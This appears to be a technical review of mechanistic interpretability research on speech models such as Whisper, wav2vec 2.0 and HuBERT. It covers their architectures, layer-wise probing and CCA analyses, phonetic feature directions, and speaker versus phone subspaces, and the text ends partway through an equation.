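# Mechanistic Interpretability of Speech and Audio Models

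## How speech models turn sound into text

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside the network. Researchers record the numbers that pass between its layers, work out what they represent, and change some of them to see how the output changes. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in text and produce text. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods as still underexplored in speech recognition.

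The models in this report belong to three families. Speech recognizers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, turn a recording into a transcript. Self-supervised encoders, which are trained on audio without transcripts, turn a recording into vectors (lists of numbers). Audio-language models combine an audio encoder with a large language model so that a user can ask questions about a recording.

### One clip through Whisper

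Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the audio is prepared. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, or 480,000 per segment. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along them in 10-millisecond steps and computes the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Taking logarithms of these energies gives a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers with 80 rows for the frequency bands and 3,000 columns for the time steps.

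Next, two convolution layers each move a small set of learned weights along the columns, mixing each column with its neighbours, three at a time. The second layer moves in steps of two columns, which leaves 1,500 vectors, each 384 numbers long in the smallest Whisper model and 1,280 in the largest. These vectors are the model's frames, or time steps, and are 20 milliseconds apart. Each frame covers more than 20 milliseconds of sound because it draws on five overlapping spectrogram columns. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) puts the span at about 65 milliseconds.

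The main part of the encoder is a stack of transformer blocks, 4 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. Each block changes the contents of the frames but keeps their number at 1,500. Whisper pads every short clip to 30 seconds (*WhiSQA*, 2025), so a five-second recording also produces 1,500 frames, 1,250 of which cover padding.

Cho and colleagues tested how much Whisper depends on individual frames by keeping only every second or third one, without retraining, and measuring the word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript). On clean read speech, the largest Whisper has an error rate of 4.31 percent. Keeping every third frame of the encoder's output raised it only to 4.69 percent, whereas keeping every third frame before the transformer blocks raised it to 16.20 percent. The encoder evidently spreads information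 across neighbouring frames, so in the large models that most studies use, a frame at the encoder's output is a poor guide to what happened in exactly those 20 milliseconds. The smallest model is much more sensitive to dropped frames. Keeping every second frame before the blocks raised its error rate from 8.86 to 21.23 percent.

The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. After a start marker, the decoder predicts one of 99 language tokens, followed by a token for the task (transcribe, or translate into English) and, if the user does not want timestamps, a token that turns them off. The words come next, followed by an end marker. If timestamps are on, the decoder also writes time tokens before and after each stretch of text, to the nearest 20 milliseconds.

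At every step the decoder consults the audio through cross-attention. It computes a query vector *q* from the text so far and compares it with a key vector *k* derived from each of the 1,500 frames. The comparison yields weights that sum to one:

weight of frame *i* = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key. The decoder adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in these proportions. When it is about to write "rice", large weights on the frames where the woman says the word would bring in the sound, while self-attention, the same operation applied to the text so far, brings in "white". Both contribute to the probability of the next token, and they can disagree.

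Whisper's decoder is trained to predict a no-speech token in place of the language token when a segment contains no speech. Radford and colleagues found that this token's probability was not enough on its own to detect silence, so they combined a threshold of 0.6 on it with a threshold of −1 on the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. A segment with a high no-speech probability can therefore still be transcribed if the decoder assigns a high enough probability to the text, which is relevant to Whisper's tendency to produce fluent text with no basis in the audio.

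OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Early versions guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many of the transcripts include names that nobody could infer from 30 seconds of sound. A short further round of training on transcripts without speaker labels removed the behaviour. Many later studies examine large-v3, which uses 128 frequency bands instead of 80. According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* model card, it trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that its predecessor, large-v2, had transcribed, so it may have inherited some of large-v2's mistakes. A faster variant has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, and OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* card reports a minor loss of quality. Recognition therefore does not depend on a deep decoder, at least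 once the shortened model has had further training.

### Encoders trained without transcripts

Self-supervised learning takes its training labels from the input itself. A text model can learn by predicting hidden words from a fixed vocabulary, but speech has no such vocabulary. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes speech as a long, continuous signal with no marked boundaries between its units. Designers therefore have to choose what the model should predict, and the two best-known encoders differ mainly in that choice.

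In wav2vec 2.0, the target is a discrete code that the model learns for itself. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, feed the raw waveform through seven convolution layers, which produce about 49 frames a second. They hide about 49 percent of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and pass the sequence to a transformer of 12 or 24 blocks. A separate module meanwhile rounds each original frame to a combination of two entries from two learned codebooks of 320 entries each, which allows 102,400 combinations. For every hidden frame *t* the transformer outputs a vector *c*ₜ, and training rewards it for being closer to the frame's true code *q*ₜ than to 100 distractor codes from other hidden frames of the same utterance:

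loss = −log [ exp(sim(*c*ₜ, *q*ₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(*c*ₜ, *q*)/κ) ].

Here sim is cosine similarity, κ is a constant (0.1), and the sum runs over the true code and the distractors. A second term in the loss encourages the model to use all its codebook entries. Because the distractors come from the same recording, what was said at that moment helps the model identify the true code much more than the speaker's voice does. To build a recognizer, Baevski and colleagues add an output layer that predicts characters from the frames and train on transcribed speech. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, 53,200 hours of untranscribed audio and a separate language model, the recognizer reached a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clean audiobook recordings.

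HuBERT keeps nearly the same architecture but replaces the learned codes with cluster labels computed in advance. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, start with 39 simple acoustic measurements per frame and sort the frames into 100 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The model learns to predict the group of each hidden frame from the audio around it, and only hidden frames count towards the loss. The researchers then cluster the trained model's sixth-layer vectors into 500 groups and train again on these better labels. The groups need not match real speech sounds. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones, because consistency lets the model learn which sounds follow which. The published models have 95 million, 317 million and 964 million parameters.

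Both methods force the encoder to include information about the surrounding audio in each frame's vector. Mohamed and colleagues call such a vector contextualized, as opposed to a localized one, which depends only on a short piece of audio. Neither encoder is trained on text in this first phase, so, unlike with Whisper, any structure researchers find in its layers before further training comes from the sound alone.

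### Language models with an audio encoder

An audio-language model has three parts: an acoustic encoder, an alignment projector and a language model (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, 2026), though some newer models have no encoder. The encoder is often Whisper's. The projector, typically a single linear map or a small network, converts the encoder's vectors to the size and kind that the language model uses for words. The *Baichuan-Omni Technical Report* (2024) describes a projector whose input is Whisper's 1,280 numbers per frame. In *Qwen-Audio* (2023), a 640-million-parameter encoder feeds a 7.7-billion-parameter language model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers.

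The projected vectors are the audio tokens. They are placed in the input sequence alongside the text tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes both with ordinary self-attention. In Whisper, by contrast, sound and text occupy separate sequences connected only by cross-attention. Some models instead convert audio into discrete codes from a finite list, which, as Luo and colleagues note, risks discarding acoustic detail.

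Whisper's 50 frames a second would quickly fill a language model's input, so designers compress them. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes pooling pairs of frames, so that each token covers about 40 milliseconds. *Voxtral* (2025) reports that a fourfold reduction gives the best trade-off between length and performance. Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gives a rate of 32 tokens per second for its Gemini models. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about music videos, compresses far more, fitting 30 seconds into 32 tokens.

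| Model | Audio per token | Tokens per minute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's encoder, uncompressed | 20 ms | 3,000 | Radford and colleagues |
| Gemini | 31 ms | 1,920 | Google |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | 1,500 | Chu and colleagues |
| Voxtral | 80 ms | 750 | *Voxtral* |
| Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B | 0.94 s | 64 | *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* |

A minute of English conversation contains perhaps 150 words, so even Voxtral uses several audio tokens per word. But too much compression reduces accuracy. In the music model, lengthening each token from 0.94 to 1.875 seconds cut accuracy from 97.3 to 70.5 percent on clips of about a minute, though each setting was trained only once.

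Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio in three stages, first on many audio tasks phrased in natural language, then on examples of good answers to instructions, and finally on pairs of answers that human annotators had marked as good and bad. All three stages train the model to produce text, and none uses labels for what individual audio tokens should mean.

### Speech sounds and the parts of a layer

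A phone is a speech sound as a speaker produces it, while a phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. English speakers release a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin". These are two phones but one English phoneme, because no two English words differ only in the puff. Hindi has words that do, so the two sounds are separate phonemes in Hindi. The opening sounds of "rice" and "lice" are separate phonemes in English but belong to the same phoneme in Japanese. A phone often lasts several frames. Researchers choose how finely to distinguish phones when they label them. On TIMIT, a five-hour corpus with detailed phonetic labels, Baevski and colleagues follow the custom of merging the labels into 39 classes, which makes the task easier than using the full set.

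The frame in the middle of the vowel of "rice" enters Whisper's encoder as a vector that describes about 65 milliseconds of the vowel. Each block computes an update from this vector and its neighbours and adds it to the vector. The running sum of the starting vector and these updates is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a later layer can still use what an earlier one contributed, and researchers can examine what each component added.

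Attention heads move information between positions. Each head performs the weighting described above with its own learned queries, keys and values. For example, a head might copy information about a preceding *r* into the vowel's frame, which would help separate "rice" from "lice". The largest Whisper model has 20 heads per attention layer. This gives 640 in the encoder and 1,280 in the decoder, where every block has both self-attention and cross-attention. Cho and colleagues cite earlier findings that the encoder's heads attend mostly to nearby frames.

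Feedforward neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of that position's vector, passes the sum through a curve that suppresses most negative values, and adds its output direction to the residual stream in proportion to the result. One neuron might be strongly active on hissing sounds such as *s* and *sh*. HuBERT's smallest version has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 blocks, or 36,864 in all.

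A speech model may have more properties to represent than it has numbers in a vector. Superposition is the hypothesis that it does so by giving each property a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a frame contains the sound *m* with strength *a* along direction *f*₁ and a barking dog with strength *b* along *f*₂, where both directions have length one. Measuring the frame along *f*₁ gives *a* + *b*(*f*₁·*f*₂). The second term is interference, which is small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and zero when no dog is barking. A model can therefore tolerate overlap between properties that seldom occur together. The overlap makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to both *m*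 and barking.

### Information present and information used

Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to study these models. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label, such as the speaker's accent, from a model's frozen activations. They inspect individual neurons or directions by collecting the sounds that activate each one most strongly. They decode a layer into words with a lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's final output stage (the logit lens uses only the last output layer). They also intervene by changing activations during a run. Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero, while activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input.

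A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, because a simple function can recover it. The model uses that information only if its output depends on it. Glazer and colleagues give two cases in which information is present but not fully used. In one, their best probe identified a speaker's gender from layer 25 of Whisper's encoder with 94.6 percent accuracy, while Qwen2-Audio, asked the same question in words, was right 87.8 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors the probe, which had 2,000 labelled examples to learn from. It also assumes that Qwen2-Audio contains Whisper's encoder unchanged, but Chu and colleagues say only that they initialized their encoder from Whisper's, and they count its parameters as trainable.

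The second case concerns recordings without speech. Glazer and colleagues took noises, music and other sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words, and trained probes on the decoder to tell them from real speech. The probes made no mistakes from layer 10 to layer 28. But the speech and non-speech recordings came from different collections, which may differ in other ways. The probes also read the decoder at its final token, when the transcript was already complete. Information that appears only at that point comes too late to prevent the transcription, and it may partly reflect how odd the text is.

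Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In the dinner order example, a researcher could record the same sentence with "lice", patch that word's frames into the run on "rice", and check whether the transcript changes. A change would show that the decoder depends on those frames. The absence of a change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the decoder may be getting the same information from neighbouring frames. Ablation can make a model seem to depend on information it doesn't use, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, and that alone can corrupt the transcript.

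## Layer-by-layer measurements of phonetic and word content

Each layer of an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT produces a vector for every frame. Researchers can compare each layer's vectors with phone and word labels and plot the results as a layer profile, which shows where each kind of content is easiest to recover. Like a probe, a layer profile shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

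### Canonical correlation analysis

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to study wav2vec 2.0 layer by layer. They preferred CCA to probes because a probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers design and train the classifier.

The method needs one vector per phone or word, but the encoder produces one per frame. Alignment software matches a known transcript to the recording and marks where each segment starts and ends. For a word, the researchers average, or "pool", the vectors of all the frames between those points. For a phone, they pool only the middle third, because neighbouring phones affect its edges. They also convert each label to a one-hot vector, which for 39 phone classes has 39 positions, with a 1 for the correct phone and 0 everywhere else.

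Let *x* be a layer's vector for a segment and *y* the label vector. CCA finds two sets of weights, *v* and *w*, that make the weighted sums of *x* and *y* correlate as strongly as possible across all segments:

(*v*₁, *w*₁) = argmax corr(*v*ᵀ*x*, *w*ᵀ*y*).

It then finds a second pair of weights the same way, requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until the number of pairs equals the length of the shorter vector. Each pair gives one correlation, written ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

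Suppose a layer has only two numbers per segment, and the data consist of two instances of *s*, (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two of *m*, (1, 3) and (3, 5). Neither number separates the phones by itself, because each can be 3 for either phone. Each number's correlation with the label is about 0.71 in absolute value. But the first number minus the second is 2 for both instances of *s* and −2 for both instances of *m*, so the weights (1, −1) give a correlation of exactly 1. The sum of the two numbers, which might reflect loudness, is 4 for one instance of each phone and 8 for the other, so it has no correlation with the label.

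A real layer yields many correlations, which projection-weighted CCA combines into a single score. The score is a weighted mean of the correlations ρᵢ, Σ αᵢρᵢ, and is at most 1. The weights αᵢ add up to one and are larger for directions that account for more of the input vectors. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the plain mean is 0.6. If the first accounts for three times as much of the input as the second, the weighted mean is 0.75.

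CCA can find a perfect correlation in noise when the vectors have more dimensions than there are segments. In *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) therefore fitted the weights on 80% of about 7,000 segments, tuned the method on another 10% and computed the score on the remaining 10%. The 2021 scores were computed on the same data used to fit the weights, but the trends across layers were similar with both methods.

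For phone and word labels, the 2021 study used mutual information instead of CCA. The researchers sorted the pooled vectors into clusters with k-means, using 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words, and measured how much a segment's cluster *c* reveals about its label *l*:

I = Σ *p*(*c*, *l*) log [ *p*(*c*, *l*) / (*p*(*c*)*p*(*l*)) ].

The mutual information is zero if knowing the cluster does not help to guess the label, and about 3.6 if the cluster always determines which of 39 phones the label is. Mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships, but k-means groups vectors by overall distance, so it can miss content that makes up only a small part of each vector.

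### The profile of wav2vec 2.0

The early layers of wav2vec 2.0 resemble a spectrogram. Pasad and colleagues found correlations above 0.75 between mel spectrogram features and the late convolution layers and first transformer layers of the 24-layer models. Training on raw waveforms evidently produced features similar to those that Whisper computes with a fixed formula.

Phonetic content peaks further up, followed by word identity. This order is clearest in the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audio, where phone scores peak at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, while word identity stays high from layer 12 to layer 18. In the 12-layer model, the phonetic and word peaks almost coincide, around layers 6 and 7. A 24-layer model trained on 960 hours doesn't show the dip between the larger model's phone peaks, so the dip seems to come from the amount of training audio rather than the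 size of the network.

Beyond the middle layers, the representations become more similar to the convolution output again. Pasad and colleagues attribute this to the training task, in which the model has to identify a code computed from that output. The model may still retain phone and word information when the scores for them fall, because self-attention may have moved it to frames outside the segment, which this method does not measure.

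After further training on transcribed speech, the upper layers no longer return towards the input. These layers change most, and layers 19 to 24 of the larger model all encode word identity better, though not always phone identity. From these measurements, Pasad and colleagues suspected that the upper layers' original weights were a poor starting point for recognition, and experiments on the 12-layer model supported this. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers to random weights before training cut the word error rate on clean recordings from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With ten hours, resetting only the top layer cut it from 11.3 to 10.9 percent. The benefit was therefore large only when transcripts were very scarce.

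### Eleven models compared

The return towards the input does not occur in every model. Pasad and colleagues compared 11 encoders in 2022 and found it most clearly in those whose training targets come from the convolution output, including wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR-53. Phone and word content is concentrated in higher layers in HuBERT and in WavLM, which learns to predict HuBERT's cluster labels from recordings with added noise or overlapping speech. An untrained network's vectors barely changed from one transformer layer to the next, so the profiles come from training, not the architecture.

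The scores also helped to predict which layers would be useful. The researchers froze the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders and trained a small model on each layer for tasks such as speech recognition and identifying a speaker's intent. Over ten combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between a layer's word score and its task performance averaged 0.90. A common alternative is to let the small model learn a weight for each layer, but these weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.66 with performance. The best single layer was always below the top two. In three of the four encoders, its recognition error rate was also 4 to 9 percent lower, in relative terms, than that of a weighted sum of all the layers.

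However, recognizers built on layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model failed to train, even though those layers had a fairly high phone score of 0.6.

### The source of HuBERT's profile

Pasad and colleagues linked the difference between the two groups to the training objective, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in both their loss and how they get their targets. Wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive loss and learns its targets as it trains, while HuBERT uses a classification loss over cluster labels that are recomputed between rounds of training. Pasad and colleagues also noted that the layer supplying the targets might matter more than the form of the loss.

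Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated these factors by training four 12-layer models, one for each combination of loss (HuBERT's usual classification loss or wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss) and refinement round. The two models in each round had identical targets, made by HuBERT's usual recipe.

The results depended heavily on the training round and very little on the loss. In both first-round models, the word score peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and then fell almost to its starting level, as in wav2vec 2.0. In both second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Second-round models also benefit indirectly from the first round's training. To test whether this explained the difference, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as both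 rounds together, but the model still resembled the first-round models. A third round of HuBERT training raised the word score again and left the phoneme score about the same, while speaker information in the last layers declined.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the top layers convert the network's internal categories into the form the targets require. First-round targets are clusters of raw acoustic measurements, which do not correspond to phones or words, so the top layers have to recover acoustic detail. Second-round targets come from a middle layer that already encodes linguistic categories. This explanation of the change is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The contrastive second-round model also took its targets from the ordinary HuBERT, so nobody has shown that using contrastive training in every round would work equally well. The experiment covered only small models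 trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks.

Multi-Resolution HuBERT, a modified HuBERT, provides further evidence that training targets shape the profile. Its middle layers run at a slower frame rate, on the theory that slower layers will represent larger units such as words, and it has an extra prediction loss partway through the network. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (Clark, Cevoli and colleagues, 2024) compared the full model with versions that lacked one of these features. The full model had an additional, earlier peak in word content near the middle of the network. Removing the extra loss eliminated this peak, but removing the slower frame rate did not. Speech recognition followed the same pattern, with word error rates of 5.85 percent for the full model, 5.82 percent without the slower rate and 6.35 percent without the extra loss.

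### When phonemes and pitch appear in training

All these profiles describe finished models. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) saved copies of 12-layer HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models throughout training, from 100 updates to 650,000, and trained a small neural-network probe on every layer of each copy. They tested phoneme identity, the boundaries between phones, and three properties of prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech): absolute pitch, pitch relative to the speaker's own range, and which syllable is stressed.

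Absolute pitch was available early and stayed near the input. By 10,000 updates the lowest two layers could account for about 82 percent of its variance, and layer 1 was the best layer at every stage. The other four properties have a common measure, F1, which combines false detections and misses into a score from 0 to 1:

| Property | F1 after 100 updates | Final F1, HuBERT | Final F1, wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer at the end (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0) |
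|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4, 1 |
| Relative pitch | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7, 5 |
| Word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7, 8 |
| Phoneme identity | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9, 8 |

Phone boundaries were nearly as easy to detect after 100 updates as at the end of training, even though linguistically they belong with phonemes. The encoder therefore did not simply acquire prosody first and phonemes later, as might be expected from infants, who respond to pitch before they settle on the phonemes of their language. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order depends on how directly a property is reflected in the acoustic signal. A boundary often coincides with a sudden change in the spectrum, whereas identifying a phoneme requires context. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (Kloots and colleagues,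 2026) had proposed the same principle for phonetic, word and grammatical structure.

The high early scores call for some caution. A network is still close to random after 100 updates, so its boundary score may come mostly from the architecture and the audio itself. The study had no control network trained on non-speech sounds, and its stress data totaled less than five minutes.

The experiment also supports Huo and Dunbar's explanation of HuBERT's profile. HuBERT's second round starts from new random weights, so Tanibata and colleagues could compare the two rounds after 250,000 updates each, with the same loss but different targets. Phoneme identity was easiest to read from layer 5 in the first round and from layer 9 in the second. Layer 5's lead was small, and each model was trained only once, so averages over groups of layers are more reliable. The average for layers 10 to 12 was 0.61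 at the end of the first round and 0.74 at the end of the second, while the average for layers 1 to 3 hardly changed. A purely linear probe showed an even larger shift.

### Voicing and other features as directions

Layer profiles locate phonetic content without revealing how the vectors encode it. Linguists describe phones by features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. The sounds *b* and *d* are voiced, while *p* and *t* are their unvoiced counterparts. If an encoder represents voicing as a direction that it adds to a phone's vector, then the step from *t* to *d* should also lead from *p* to *b*:

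*r*(b) ≈ *r*(p) + *r*(d) − *r*(t),

where *r* is the pooled vector of a phone. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this arithmetic for 19 features in 24-layer English encoders. They measured cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point the same way. An analogy counted as successful if the computed vector was more similar to real instances of *b* than a random other phone was, but less similar than two instances of *b* were to each other.

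On 236 sets of four phones from English recordings, the success rate was 94 percent in HuBERT's last layer, 92 percent in WavLM's last layer and 61 percent in a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0. It was 19 percent for a standard set of acoustic measurements and zero for mel spectrograms. The test is easier because the calculation starts from *p*, which already resembles *b* more than most phones do, but the acoustic measurements mostly failed despite the same advantage.

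A repeat of the test used recordings from 95 other languages, where 68 percent of the analogies involved at least one phone absent from the English data. WavLM still succeeded on 93 percent, but HuBERT dropped to 45 percent and wav2vec 2.0 to 39 percent. The additive structure can therefore extend to unfamiliar sounds, though this depends heavily on the model.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the length of a feature's vector matters. For voicing, they subtracted the average vector of unvoiced consonants from that of voiced ones, multiplied the difference by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result to the frames of a phone in WavLM's last layer. A vocoder, a separate network, then converted the altered vectors into audio. Vocal fold vibration started earlier in the audio when they added the voicing direction to *b* and later when they subtracted it. Adding the nasal direction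 weakened the burst of *b* and introduced the low murmur of an *m*. For all eight features tested this way, the acoustic measurements changed gradually in the direction that phonetics predicts.

This intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity score, but it changes the vocoder's output. It therefore shows that another network can decode these directions as voicing or nasality, not that WavLM's own layers use them. Choi and colleagues used only one type of vocoder, whose properties may have influenced the result.

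*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses similar directions but represents each phone by its central frame, on the grounds that the arithmetic holds more reliably for that frame than for an average over the whole phone.

### Word sound and word meaning

Testing whether these encoders represent what words mean is harder, because the sound of a word nearly always identifies it. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0's word vectors with GloVe embeddings, which are computed from how often words appear near each other in written text. The correlation peaked in layers 7 and 8 of the 12-layer model and layers 14 to 16 of the 24-layer one. They also compared similarities between the encoder's word vectors with human ratings of similarity in meaning, using 11 sets of word pairs. The encoder matched the ratings better than spelling similarity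 or vectors trained to capture a word's sound, but less well than GloVe.

The correlation with GloVe is weak evidence that the encoders represent meaning. An encoder that represented only sound would still distinguish most words, and CCA could then learn to match each word to its GloVe vector. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that the encoders' vectors correlate with parts of speech and categories of meaning, but the same problem applies. The comparison with human ratings mostly avoids this problem because it involves no fitting to meanings, though words with related meanings sometimes also sound alike.

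Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, compared the cosine similarity of vectors for synonyms and near-homophones (words that differ in only a few phonemes, such as "mind" and "mound"). Near-homophones were more similar than synonyms in every layer of all six encoders. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs, so the vectors may contain some information about meaning. English words and their equivalents in other languages were also more similar than random pairs, although some of those equivalents are cognates that sound alike.

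Choi and colleagues also questioned the practical evidence that speech encoders represent meaning. Encoders classify spoken commands by intent with over 99 percent accuracy on one popular dataset. But a simple classifier given only the number of times each word appeared in a command reached 100 percent, so a model can succeed on that dataset by recognizing words alone.

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, object that cosine similarity combines all of a vector's dimensions. If meaning occupies a small part of the vector, larger differences in sound can mask it. Choi and colleagues had similarly conceded that vectors can contain information that doesn't determine how far apart they are.

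Huo and Dunbar removed phoneme information from the models' vectors before testing for words. They predicted each frame's vector from its phoneme label with linear regression, subtracted the prediction, and trained a linear probe to identify the word from what was left. They then did the same with pairs and triplets of neighbouring phonemes. On the original vectors, the probe chose among 8,217 words with just over 90 percent accuracy in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing single phonemes left this pattern intact. Removing triplets lowered accuracy substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy in those layers stayed well above the 50.3 percent achievable by guessing the most common word for each triplet.

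Removing phoneme information also made HuBERT's vectors better for discovering words without a transcript. In a test that cut speech into likely words and grouped the pieces, the average difference in phonemes between members of a group fell from 0.508 to 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1. Information about individual phonemes apparently obscured larger patterns, which supports the objection to cosine similarity.

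The subtraction did not remove all phoneme information. In the middle layers, a probe could still identify about 28 percent of phonemes, compared with 11.6 percent for always guessing the most common one. The method section also does not specify whether frames from the same spoken word can appear in both the training and test data. If they can, the probe could score well partly by recognizing a particular recording of the word.

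Even taken at face value, the result concerns word identity, not meaning. A frame in the middle of "rice" seems to contain information about the whole word, beyond the sounds immediately around it. Huo and Dunbar point out that the encoder could achieve this by collecting phonemes from a longer stretch of speech, without representing the word as a unit or encoding its meaning.

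## Probes for speaker, accent, language and background noise

Probes recover a speaker's identity, gender and accent from speech encoders' vectors, along with some properties of the recording. A word sounds different when another person says it or when it is recorded in a kitchen instead of a studio, but an encoder that only had to identify the word could discard these differences.

### Separate directions for voices and speech sounds

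Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied how an encoder represents the speaker and the speech sound, or phone, in the same vector. Any speaker can say any phone, so the two vary independently, and the researchers expected a good encoder to represent them along separate directions. They tested two designs that predict upcoming audio from past audio instead of filling in hidden stretches. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learns to pick the true upcoming frame out of a set of decoys, while autoregressive predictive coding (APC) predicts the frame's values directly.

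The researchers averaged all the frames from each of 40 audiobook readers' recordings. Every reader says a broad mix of phones, so the average mostly cancels the phones and leaves the voice. They also averaged all the frames of each of 39 phones, which cancels the voices and leaves the phone. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each set of averages. This produced a ranked list of speaker directions and another of phone directions.

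The speaker directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Liu and colleagues measured how close the speaker and phone subspaces are to orthogonal using absolute cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. In the larger of their two CPC models, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

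These numbers are less impressive than they look, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The closest of 39 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. A comparison with untrained networks is more convincing. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the two strongest speaker directions in an untrained CPC network align closely with the two strongest phone directions, so training seems to make these directions less aligned.

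Mohamed and colleagues measure the overlap with a single score. They remove the speaker directions from the phone averages one at a time, strongest first, and record how much of the variation among the phones remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is large if the phones still differ after the speaker directions are removed. All six trained encoders they tested, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, scored high. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models, so the architecture may partly explain the high scores.

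Layers that separated the two kinds of information more clearly also tended to give more accurate phone probes, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 in the five transformer models. Isotropy, meaning here how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions, predicted phone accuracy even better, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.90 in the trained models. This is plausible because phones that differ mainly along one or two directions are hard to tell apart. But each correlation was computed across the layers of a single model and does not establish a cause.

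Gender is an exception to the separation. Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for each of the 1,560 combinations of speaker and phone, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. The strongest direction orders sounds from fricatives such as *s* to vowels in the same way for every speaker. The second and third vary with both gender and phone. Of the top 13, only the last reflects the speaker alone. The analysis also suggested that one speaker listed as male in the corpus is a woman.

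*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) applies the same idea to neighbouring phones. It hypothesizes that a frame in the vowel of "rice" also encodes the preceding *r* and the following *s*, each in its own subspace, which would let the model represent their order.

### Removing the speaker directions

If voices and phones occupy orthogonal subspaces, a researcher should be able to remove one without harming the other. For a frame's vector *z* and a speaker direction *v* of length one, Liu and colleagues compute

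*z*′ = *z* − (*z*·*v*)*v*,

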